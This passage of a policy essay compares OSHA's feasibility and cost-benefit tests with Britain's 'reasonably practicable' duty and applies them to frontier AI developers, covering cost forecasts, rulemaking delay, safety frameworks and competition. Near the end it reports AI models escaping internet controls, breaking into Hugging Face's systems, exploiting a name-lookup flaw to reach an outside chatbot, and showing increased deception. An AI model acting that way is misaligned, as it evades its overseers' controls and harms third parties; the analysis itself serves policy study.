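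OSHA's feasibility analysis gave a clearer answer. At a limit of 1, compliance would have cost electroplating firms 2.7% of their revenue, or 65% of their profits, and OSHA thought this could change the industry's competitive structure. At a limit of 5, it expected few if any closures. The wide range of estimated benefits did not affect this analysis, because OSHA had to predict only what costs firms could bear.

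The result of a cost-benefit analysis, like that of a feasibility analysis, depends on how the regulator defines the industry. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit overturned the EPA's plan to phase out asbestos. Across all the products it covered, the plan would have saved 148 or 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $4 million a life. But the court also looked at asbestos pipe on its own, where the plan would have cost $128 million to $227 million to save three lives, or $43 million to $76 million each.

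Both sides of this debate pay too little attention to technology. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a study in the *Harvard Law Review*, found that technological rather than economic feasibility had set the limit in each of the four recent OSHA health standards it examined. For chromium, OSHA rejected a limit of 1 largely because many workplaces could not achieve it through ventilation and changes in working methods. About 9.5% of exposed employees would have needed respirators, compared with 3.5% at the limit of 5 that OSHA adopted. OSHA estimated that 45 years of exposure at 5 would still cause 10 to 45 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers.

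OSHA stops lowering a limit when ordinary engineering can reduce exposure no further, however large an industry's profits. The danger of imposing excessive costs on rich industries is therefore smaller than Masur and Posner's argument suggests. Their complaint about too little regulation is stronger, however, because OSHA does not count respirators when it decides how low a limit can go, even though they might have protected chromium workers further at a price the industries could afford.

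### Whether "feasible" means enough

OSHA's choice to leave respirators out also suggests that "feasible" gives the agency a good deal of discretion, and some judges think it gives too much. Under the US Constitution, Congress makes the laws, and it may let an agency fill in the details only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to follow. In the benzene case, Rehnquist found no adequate guidance in the text or history of section 6(b)(5), according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Industrial Union Dept AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*.

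Rehnquist repeated the objection in the cotton dust case, this time with Burger's support. Congress could have ordered OSHA to compare costs with benefits, forbidden it to do so or let it choose. Rehnquist argued that by writing "feasible", Congress had avoided the decision and passed it to the Secretary. The majority answered that Congress had already struck the balance in favor of health. That answer settles whether OSHA should compare costs with benefits, but not how much damage an industry must suffer before a rule becomes infeasible.

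The objection is stronger for hazards that section 6(b)(5) does not cover. The section applies only to toxic materials and harmful physical agents, such as noise. For falls, fires or moving machinery, OSHA relies mainly on the broader requirement that a standard be "reasonably necessary or appropriate". It did so in the 1980s for its lockout and tagout rule, which requires employers to lock or label a machine's power supply so that nobody starts the machine while a worker is repairing it. OSHA claimed that it could require anything between no protection and the most that was feasible. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit said this much freedom would raise a serious constitutional problem, and sent the rule back. It suggested cost-benefit analysis as one acceptable way to narrow OSHA's choice.

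OSHA declined the suggestion, offering six other criteria and saying that any safety standard must also provide a "high degree of worker protection". Pacific Legal Foundation's *Is OSHA unconstitutional?* recounts that the D.C. Circuit accepted this in 1994 because it meant that OSHA could no longer do nothing and could "deviate only modestly" from the stringency that section 6(b)(5) requires. The foundation, which often litigates against federal regulation, does not think this settled the question. It cites *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), in which the Supreme Court upheld part of the Clean Air Act but said that an agency cannot cure an unlawful grant of power by limiting itself.

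An Ohio furnace contractor raised the question again in *Allstates Refractory Contractors v. Su* (2023), arguing that Congress had given OSHA no real principle for writing safety standards. The Sixth Circuit rejected the argument 2–1, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, although Justice Thomas would have taken it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a different agency's powers and kept the intelligible-principle test. That ruling makes a successful challenge to section 6(b)(5) less likely, since "feasible" gives OSHA more direction than "reasonably necessary or appropriate" does.

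The White House has put more pressure on OSHA than the courts have. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new one they propose. The next month he ordered them to look for rules that rest on unlawful delegations and rules whose significant private costs exceed their public benefits. The second order in effect applies Rehnquist's objection and Powell's test to every rule already in force. But a president cannot amend the OSH Act by executive order, so OSHA would still have to take comments, compile a record and satisfy section 6(b)(5) to relax a chromium or silica limit.

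The feasibility test covers only a narrow set of workplace hazards. Congress put health ahead of ordinary cost for hazards such as dust and fumes, where a regulator can keep lowering the exposure limit until the industry can no longer comply. For hazards that resemble machine accidents, OSHA has more room to consider cost alongside other factors. A legislature that wanted the stricter rule for AI developers would therefore have to write the priority of safety into the statute, not just copy OSHA's general powers. It would also have to specify which requirement the regulator should tighten, such as the minimum number of weeks of testing before release.

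### Rare catastrophes from AI

American agencies would probably have to compare the costs and benefits of any major AI rule, whatever test Congress chose. Presidents since Reagan have ordered them to make this comparison for significant rules, though a statute can require them to base the final decision on something else, as the OSH Act does for toxic substances.

For a rare catastrophe, the benefit of a safety rule is the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. Suppose an AI system could cause an accident that killed a million people. At a round figure of $10 million per death, the harm would be $10 trillion. A rule costing $2 billion a year would be worthwhile if it reduced the annual chance of the accident by more than 1 in 5,000. The rule would be worth $20 billion a year if the true reduction were 1 in 500, but only $200 million if it were 1 in 50,000. There is no record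 of similar accidents to show which estimate is right. The $10 million figure is also doubtful, because agencies derive such figures from the extra pay workers accept for small risks to themselves, not from deaths on this scale.

The equity argument is weaker here than it was for chromium, because mostly the same people would face the danger and pay for the safeguard. If 300 million people shared both equally, a 1 in 5,000 reduction would be worth about $6.67 a year to each of them and cost them the same amount, so comparing individuals gives the same answer as comparing totals. But Masur and Posner's complaint about too little regulation becomes more serious. A regulator bound by the feasibility test could not impose a rule that would ruin a fragile AI industry, even if the expected harm were many times what the industry was worth.

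People disagree about whether cost-benefit analysis would block such rules in practice. An agency can easily put the cost of a delayed model in dollars but may have to describe a catastrophe in words. Masur and Posner (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*, expect courts to examine agencies' analyses more closely, and they see the asbestos ruling as an early sign of this. A judge who did so might well reject a rule whose benefits could be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion. But courts have usually let an agency leave a benefit unquantified if it explains why. Sunstein has suggested that even a $600 million rule to prevent a financial crisis could survive without a figure for its benefits.

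A regulator that used OSHA's test instead of cost-benefit analysis would still have to estimate the danger. If courts read an AI statute as the plurality read the OSH Act, the regulator would first have to show that the risk was significant. OSHA could eventually point to workers exposed to benzene who had developed leukemia. A regulator trying to prevent an AI accident that has never happened would have to persuade a court with forecasts, experiments and smaller incidents before considering what the industry could afford.

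## What the record shows about cost forecasts and delay

Anyone weighing the cost of a safeguard in advance has to rely on a forecast. If the forecast is too high, OSHA may choose a weaker limit for a whole industry, or a British employer may wrongly conclude that it can leave the safeguard out. If such forecasts are usually too high, the argument that a safeguard is too expensive deserves less weight.

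### Forecast and actual costs

*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) is the fullest comparison of predictions made during OSHA rulemakings with what firms later did and spent. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, studied eight standards, using published case studies for three and commissioning new research on the other five. For some standards, it examined only one of the affected industries.

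| Standard | Industry studied | Forecast cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (1974) | Vinyl chloride and PVC makers | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust (1978) | Textile mills | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year |
| Lead (1978) | Lead recyclers | $150 million for equipment | At most $20 million by early 1994 |
| Ethylene oxide (1984) | Hospitals | $23.7 million a year | At least slightly more |
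| Formaldehyde (1987) | Metal foundries | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year |
| Grain handling (1987) | Grain elevators and mills | $41.4–68.8 million a year | Not known |
| Power presses (1988) | Manufacturers | $49–77 million a year | Very little, because hardly any firms adopted the optional device |
| Powered platforms (1989) | High-rise owners and maintenance firms | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

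OSHA cut the exposure limit for vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, from 500 parts per million to 1, although its own consultant thought the new limit infeasible. The $1 billion forecast also came from the consultant, and OSHA published no estimate of its own. Companies argued that the rule threatened most of the industry's plants. OSHA allowed up to seven years for full compliance, but the plants achieved it in about 18 months. They mostly used methods that OSHA had expected, such as fixing leaks and improving ventilation. Within a year, producers had also adopted a new "stripping" process that made PVC more efficiently and reduced workers' exposure. Its developers earned money by licensing it to others.

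Cotton mills also found a cheaper way to comply. OSHA had based its estimate on adding ventilation and enclosures to old machines, but many mills bought new machines that worked faster and gave off less dust. Foundries switched to resins that contained less formaldehyde, and suppliers kept improving these resins and sold them abroad.

These cases add to the argument for a common rule. In the two-firm example, such a rule may reduce the 2 that each firm pays for the safeguard as well as the 3 in lost sales, because suppliers have more reason to develop a cheaper safeguard if a whole industry has to buy one than if one firm buys it alone.

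The lead recyclers are the main counterexample. They spent far less than OSHA had forecast, but only because most of them had not complied. In early 1994, lead levels in the air at most of their plants still exceeded the old limit of 200 micrograms, let alone the new limit of 50. They relied heavily on respirators, protective clothing and washing facilities, and OSHA's inspectors seem to have tolerated this. OSHA had expected recyclers to adopt a cleaner type of furnace, but the only American recycler that used it went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. The price of lead had also fallen sharply. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that many more recyclers would probably have closed if they had spent what OSHA forecast.

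Some forecasts were too low. Foundries that installed ventilation to control formaldehyde paid much more than OSHA had predicted. Hospitals spent more than expected on controlling exposure to ethylene oxide, a gas for sterilizing equipment, partly because many reduced exposure well below the legal limit. They did so because their managers worried about the health effects of low doses and about future lawsuits.

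OSHA's conclusions about feasibility were more accurate than its figures. The study concluded that OSHA had been right about technological feasibility in seven of the eight cases and about economic feasibility in six. The lead case was unclear on both. OSHA was wrong about the economics of the power press rule, which let firms use a sensor to start the press if an outside organization certified the equipment. OSHA relied on an analysis from the first half of the 1980s, but by 1988 the risk of lawsuits had grown so much that no outside organization wanted to do the certification.

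The industry-wide test can therefore give the right answer despite a large error in the cost forecast, as long as the industry could have afforded the higher figure. The British comparison is more sensitive to such errors. Suppose a safeguard would cost 100 and prevent harm worth 100, and the disproportion factor is 3. An employer that overestimates the cost fourfold, roughly the error in the vinyl chloride forecast, will compare 400 with 300 and leave the safeguard out. An error that large may be rare, because a quote for one machine guard is probably much more reliable than a forecast for a whole industry. It is more likely where nobody has installed the safeguard before.

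### Cotton dust twenty years later

OSHA later reviewed the cotton dust standard and summarized the results in *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (2000). It compared equipment costs alone and found an even larger gap between forecast and actual spending than the 1995 study had. OSHA had forecast $550 million, at the low end of the estimates available in the 1970s, but mills spent $153 million in the same year's dollars, a little over a quarter of the forecast.

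Brown lung had become rare by the time of the review, when 0.68% of cotton textile workers had it, down from about 20% in the early 1970s and 12% just before OSHA issued the standard in 1978. The number of workers with the disease fell from about 50,000 in 1970 to 12,000 in 1978 and 700 by the review. OSHA had expected 13% of yarn workers to have at least the mildest grade of the disease at the new limit. That forecast may not be directly comparable with the 0.68% figure, partly because the standard also required medical checks and moved affected workers to less dusty jobs.

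Much of the fall in numbers came before the standard existed. The industry employed fewer people by 1978, and some firms had reduced their dust after new studies confirmed the problem and OSHA announced plans to regulate. A slow rulemaking can therefore do some good before it ends, at least if firms believe a rule is coming.

Productivity in the textile industry grew by 2.5% a year from 1972 to 1979 and by 3.5% a year from 1979 to 1991. OSHA gave the dust standard some of the credit, because it had encouraged mills to buy better machines. But mills also had a strong reason to modernize because foreign competition was intensifying, and according to the Office of Technology Assessment, modernization reduced dust largely as a by-product. Some mills would have bought the new machines even without the standard. Any estimate of the standard's cost therefore depends on how much of the price of a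 faster, cleaner loom an accountant assigns to health, and no method of dividing that price is clearly right.

The review is less informative about closures. OSHA reported that the number of establishments with fewer than 20 employees rose by 21% between 1977 and 1992, and that sales in the main cotton-using industries doubled from $20 billion in 1982 to $40 billion in 1998. These figures make it unlikely that the standard ruined the industry. But OSHA's notice omits the number of mills that closed and any import figures, and the number of small firms can rise even when many fail. The sales figures also end while trade agreements still limited textile imports, so they cannot show how the mills would have coped with a domestic safety cost under freer trade.

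Eight cases are also too few to support a general rule that safeguards cost a third of what people predict. By 1995 OSHA had issued about two dozen major health standards and nearly five dozen safety standards. The researchers did not choose their cases to be representative, and they deliberately included several of the most controversial. They argued that this made their finding stronger, since compliance should have been hardest in those cases. That argument is reasonable, but all eight were rules that OSHA had decided were feasible. If OSHA rejected a stricter limit because the forecast cost was too high, nobody paid the real cost, so the forecast can't be checked.

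### Who knows what a safeguard costs

The $550 million forecast was close to the $543 million that two employees of equipment makers had estimated for the cotton industry. These witnesses kept the data behind their total confidential, and the U.S. Supreme Court let OSHA rely on the total anyway. The ruling prevents an industry from defeating a standard by withholding evidence that OSHA needs, but it does not give OSHA a good estimate. The industry's figure was the lower of the two that OSHA had, yet it was more than three times what mills spent on equipment. The witnesses worked for companies that sold dust controls, which may explain why they priced dust controls instead of new looms.

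OSHA still has trouble getting better information. It usually gathers data for a new standard by visiting workplaces. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that OSHA generally makes these visits with the employer's permission, not under its inspection powers. The employers who let OSHA in are probably not a fair sample of their industries. OSHA can survey an industry instead, but designing the survey and getting White House approval takes at least a year. OSHA's regulatory analysis office, which analyzes the results, had only 16 or 17 professionals at its peak in the 1980s and fewer than a dozen by 1995.

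The British burden of proof gives employers a reason to produce their figures only when somebody challenges them, and employers cannot produce information they don't have. A textile mill owner in 1978 knew the price of a ventilation system, but may not have known how cheaply the mill could control dust by replacing its machines. HSE has much the same problem as OSHA when it estimates the cost of a new regulation for a whole industry.

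### How long American standards take

GAO examined all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public sign of work on a standard to the final rule.

| Period | Standards issued | Average time from start to final rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 months |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 months |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 months |
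| 2010 | 1 | No average |

The slowest standard, on scaffolds in construction, took 19 years. The fastest, on 428 air contaminants, took 15 months. The Eleventh Circuit struck it down in 1992, partly because OSHA had analyzed industries in broad sectors, which had saved time.

Current and former officials and outside experts gave GAO three main reasons for the delays. Congress and successive presidents have added procedural steps since 1980, such as consulting panels of small businesses. OSHA's priorities have also changed, so staff stop work on one standard to turn to another. And OSHA expects judges to examine its evidence closely. It must show that a standard is feasible for each affected industry, which means finding out how each one uses a substance and what controlling it would cost.

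It is less clear how much delay comes from OSHA's fear of losing in court. EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a trade press report on the study, says several experts thought past defeats had led OSHA to try to make its standards impervious to challenge. OSHA officials replied that they generally do not try, because they expect a lawsuit whatever they do. A GAO official also admitted that in some cases the auditors could not tell why a standard had taken so long.

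OSHA can work faster when Congress or a court sets a deadline. Nine of the 58 standards had one, and these took an average of 55 months. At least three of the nine were also exempt from some of the usual procedures, so the deadlines may not fully explain the faster pace. OSHA may also issue an emergency temporary standard without the usual public comments, but it issued none between 1983 and GAO's report because it found the legal conditions so hard to meet. It used this power again during the COVID-19 pandemic, but in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its rule that large employers require vaccination or regular testing.

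The average of 93 months leaves out standards OSHA had not finished. OSHA began work on its silica standard in 1997, was still working on it when GAO reported in 2012, and issued it in 2016, after about 19 years. The average also does not include the time a standard allows for compliance.

A finished standard can also go out of date. The federal research institute for occupational health had recommended a limit of 0.1 parts per million for ethylene oxide, but in 1984 OSHA set the limit at 1 part per million because instruments could not measure lower levels reliably. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, researchers had demonstrated better instruments by 1986 or 1987. The OSH Act does not require OSHA to review its standards regularly, so an improvement like this does not automatically lead to a stricter limit.

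### The British duty in practice

The British duty has no such waiting period. An employer owes it as soon as the hazard exists, and must reconsider what is reasonably practicable when a better instrument becomes available. But it may be a long time before anyone tests the employer's judgment. The miner Edwards died in 1947, and the Court of Appeal ruled on the roadway in 1949. The judgment on shipyard deafness came in 1984 and concerned precautions that had been due since 1963. The Supreme Court decided the knitting case in 2011, two decades after the last relevant exposures. In each case the duty applied while the harm was happening but did not prevent it.

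These were compensation claims, which concern harm that has already happened. HSE inspectors can act sooner, by ordering an employer to fix a breach by a set date or by stopping dangerous work immediately. The campaign on engineered stone is meant to reach a trade before more workers fall ill. Prosecution is much rarer. HSE completed about 250 criminal cases in the year to March 2024 and won convictions in roughly nine out of ten. Britain has well over a million employers, so one that leaves out a safeguard is unlikely to have to defend the decision in court unless somebody gets hurt.

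The two kinds of delay affect competition differently. An American firm that wants a safeguard may wait many years for a standard, and if it acts before then, it bears the full cost of acting alone. Once the standard takes effect, its rivals face the same requirement at about the same time. A British firm's rivals have a legal reason to buy the safeguard from the beginning, but some will gamble that no inspector visits.

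### Why death rates do not settle it

Britain looks far safer than the United States on official counts of workplace deaths, though these counts may not be a reliable way to compare the two legal tests. HSE counted 138 workers killed in accidents in the year to March 2024, about 0.4 for every 100,000 workers. The American count for 2023 was 5,283, or 3.5 for every 100,000 full-time workers.

But the two governments count workplace deaths differently. The American figure includes murders at work and crashes on public roads, while the British one leaves out most road deaths. Estimates within the United States also vary widely by method. For 1992, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 6,083 workplace deaths, while the National Safety Council, a private safety organization, estimated 9,200. The council's estimate was higher even though it left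 out homicides, which made up 16% of the bureau's total. Differences in the work people do, such as how many drive trucks or cut timber, also affect the comparison between the two countries.

More fundamentally, these counts leave out deaths from disease, which most exposure limits are meant to prevent. The cotton dust standard could have saved thousands of people from fatal lung disease without changing the American accident rate. Most fatal accidents involve hazards such as falls and vehicles, to which section 6(b)(5) does not apply. The American rate fell from 17.2 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1972 to 7.7 in 1993, according to the council's figures, but jobs also moved from factories to services over those years. No one can tell from such totals how much either legal test contributed.

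### The pace of AI

Delay in regulating something matters more when it changes quickly. The best recent evidence on the speed of AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and Anthropic is a leading frontier AI developer. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

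METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement, based on a combined index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the result to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may differ.

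An average OSHA standard takes 93 months. If that doubled pace continued for that long, a developer would make about 15 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate before the final rule appeared. OSHA's fastest rule took 15 months, enough time for two and a half years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Nobody knows whether the pace will hold for 93 months, but a rule can go wrong after much less than 15 years of change. The power press rule failed because its economic analysis was a few years old.

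METR also faced the problem that the developer holds the information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's staff had at least seen the evidence, whereas OSHA had not seen the cotton industry's cost data. But an American regulator has to publish the basis for a rule and let rivals comment on it, so a developer would have a competitive reason to withhold the information the regulator most needed.

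A duty like the British one would apply to a new model immediately, and the developer would have to produce its own evidence if challenged. Court rulings would still come late. If a case took two years, as the mine roadway case did, the judges would be deciding whether a safeguard had been reasonable for a model that was by then about four years behind, measured at the earlier rate of progress. An inspector could act much sooner, but only with enough expertise to judge a safeguard for which there might be no established good practice.

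## How competition enters AI developers' safety decisions

The leading AI developers publish their own safety policies, usually called frameworks, which describe the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each included a clause in a framework that gives the company some freedom to do less if its rivals do less. No regulator had to approve these clauses, and the companies can rewrite them.

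### What the frameworks allow

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. It appears in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a model reaches a "High" level of capability in one of these areas, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, the model also needs such safeguards during development.

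The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in the same area. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

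OpenAI's announcement of the framework mentioned only rivals that release such a model. The framework also covers rivals that have developed one but not released it, although outsiders can rarely find out how a company guards an unreleased model.

Rivals' models also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its internal advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are adequate, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The conditions in the clause do not apply to these judgments, so a rival's release could influence how much protection OpenAI considers sufficient without OpenAI announcing a change of policy. However, OpenAI does promise to publish its reasons for major releases.

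Anthropic gave competition a larger role in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards were inadequate, unless a rival had already gone ahead without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from stronger ones that it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Broadly, it now promises to delay development for the sake of the stronger measures only while it believes it has a significant lead.

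Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took a similar position in version 2 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in February 2025 and since revised. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the procedures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to remain more careful than its least careful rival.

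| | Who decides | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The change itself, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Regular public reports on risk, with sensitive material removed |
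| Google DeepMind, version 2 (February 2025) | Internal councils | No announcement that it is relying on rivals' conduct, though it aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

OpenAI's clause may not last much longer. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

### Marginal risk

OpenAI's clause is headed "Marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to the risk already present, for example from models that rivals have released. Soon after OpenAI published the clause, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it from people including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats from advanced AI.

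The main objection to judging models this way is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose every developer may release a model that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%. After ten releases, the risk could be about 2.6 times what it was at the start, even if every developer follows the rule. OpenAI does not say how large an increase counts as meaningful.

Two developers can also each use the other's release to justify their own. Suppose the annual chance of a serious attack is 1% if neither releases an unprotected model, 5% if one does and 6% if both do. Each can argue that the other will release its model anyway, so its own release adds only one percentage point. If both act on that argument, the chance rises by five points, although together they have accepted responsibility for only two.

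OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but it still lets the least careful company influence every other company's safeguards. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and a careless rival stood at 3, OpenAI could go from 9 to 4 and keep that promise. It would still have to conclude that the drop did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The most natural reading is that OpenAI would compare the resulting risk with the risk after the rival's release, which is already higher than before.

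Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline. It judges whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021, so a dangerous ability cannot start to look harmless just because several newer models share it. OpenAI could also measure the rise in total risk since a fixed year when it decides on safeguards, but the clause does not require this.

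Developers reply that a safeguard may achieve very little if only one company adopts it. OpenAI's framework says a careless rival could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a weapon, and one company trains its model to refuse them. If 90 of them can get the same help from a rival's model, the refusals stop at most 10. If the rival then trains its model to refuse too, that stops the other 90. The developers' argument is valid as far as it goes, but it supports making both companies refuse more than it supports letting both help.

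The argument is also much stronger for safeguards against misuse than for safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. A would-be attacker can switch to another company's model, but a safeguard that keeps a developer's own model from breaking into other people's computers works whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers both kinds of safeguard.

In the clause, OpenAI reserves the right to lower a safeguard because a rival has made it less useful. That is a claim about the safeguard's benefit, and the clause does not mention cost. The firm in the two-firm example, by contrast, objected that it would lose sales by paying alone. A company under competitive pressure has a motive to exaggerate how much less useful a safeguard has become, and OpenAI can act on its own assessment without outside agreement.

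### Whether competition has prevented safeguards

Many people in the AI industry think competition has affected developers' safety decisions. In July 2026, signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that "intense competitive pressure" meant no single developer could risk slowing down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, some developers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

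OpenAI then slowed down anyway, after an incident in July. During a cybersecurity test, one of its research models got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI also concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company reported that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone was adding roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored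 models.

OpenAI said it would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). One would expect this of a company whose rivals do not have to pay the same cost, though OpenAI may have had other reasons.

Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI was therefore bearing the burden of a safety measure that its rival was not. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

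OpenAI paused work again the next month, after another model gained outside access. On September 20, an AI agent working on a training task that involved searching for information found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the task took two and a half hours, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted until October 1, while the company investigated and added two independent barriers.

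During that pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been about to release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. The model had also shown more deception, according to Reuters (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

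In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public.

These decisions are good evidence against the claim that no developer can adopt a safeguard its rivals do without, but weaker evidence about long delays. The September pause lasted 11 days. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, a rival could make as much progress in that time as it would have made in about three weeks at the earlier rate. That is a real loss, but one OpenAI could hope to recover. A six-month pause would be much harder to sustain alone. OpenAI also acted after embarrassing failures, when continuing as before might have driven away customers or brought in regulators.

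Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the shift toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in US developers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). This suggests that he sees some commercial value in restraint. If customers and investors reward a careful company, it loses less by acting alone than the two-firm example assumes. Altman also told a journalist that the pause would affect later models and that OpenAI still expected to release new ones soon, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

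However, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests to "just a few days", according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. There may be a more innocent explanation. In its framework, published the same month, OpenAI favored automated tests because it was releasing models more often, and an automated test can take less time without being less thorough. But competition probably explains part of why OpenAI was releasing models more often.

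OpenAI also removed persuasion, such as the large-scale spread of political disinformation, from the risks the framework covers. It said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies would address it. That explanation does not involve rivals, so it would be wrong to attribute every weakened commitment to competition.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is a clearer case, because the company gave up a commitment and named competition as a reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. However, the commitment was about future models, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it.

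Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored the work it considered most dangerous but not every training run in which a model used tools. It extended the monitoring only after the model had escaped. Competitive pressure may have discouraged it from using the extra computing power earlier, but OpenAI says only that it had concentrated on the highest-risk work. Outsiders cannot tell whether competition delayed the wider monitoring or OpenAI had not thought it necessary.

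### Attempts to bind several companies

By late 2026, the White House, California and the European Union had all taken steps toward common rules for AI developers, though none went as far as an OSHA exposure limit.

On September 29, 2026, companies made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A shared deadline reduces the disadvantage of going first. But nobody has to decide whether a company can afford to comply, because a company that finds the accord too expensive can leave.

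California's SB 53 has been binding since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. If they make an important change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

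SB 53 accounts for cost mainly through its revenue threshold, which exempts smaller developers from the most demanding duties. It has no test for whether a safeguard would be too expensive for a large developer or for the industry, and it hardly needs one, because developers choose their own safeguards. A company could therefore comply with the law while keeping a clause that lets it do less when its rivals do less.

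The law may not even require OpenAI to respect the conditions in its clause. In May 2026 the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets SB 53 and the European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If only the newer document counts as the framework that SB 53 requires, California might have no power to act when OpenAI breaks a promise in the older one.

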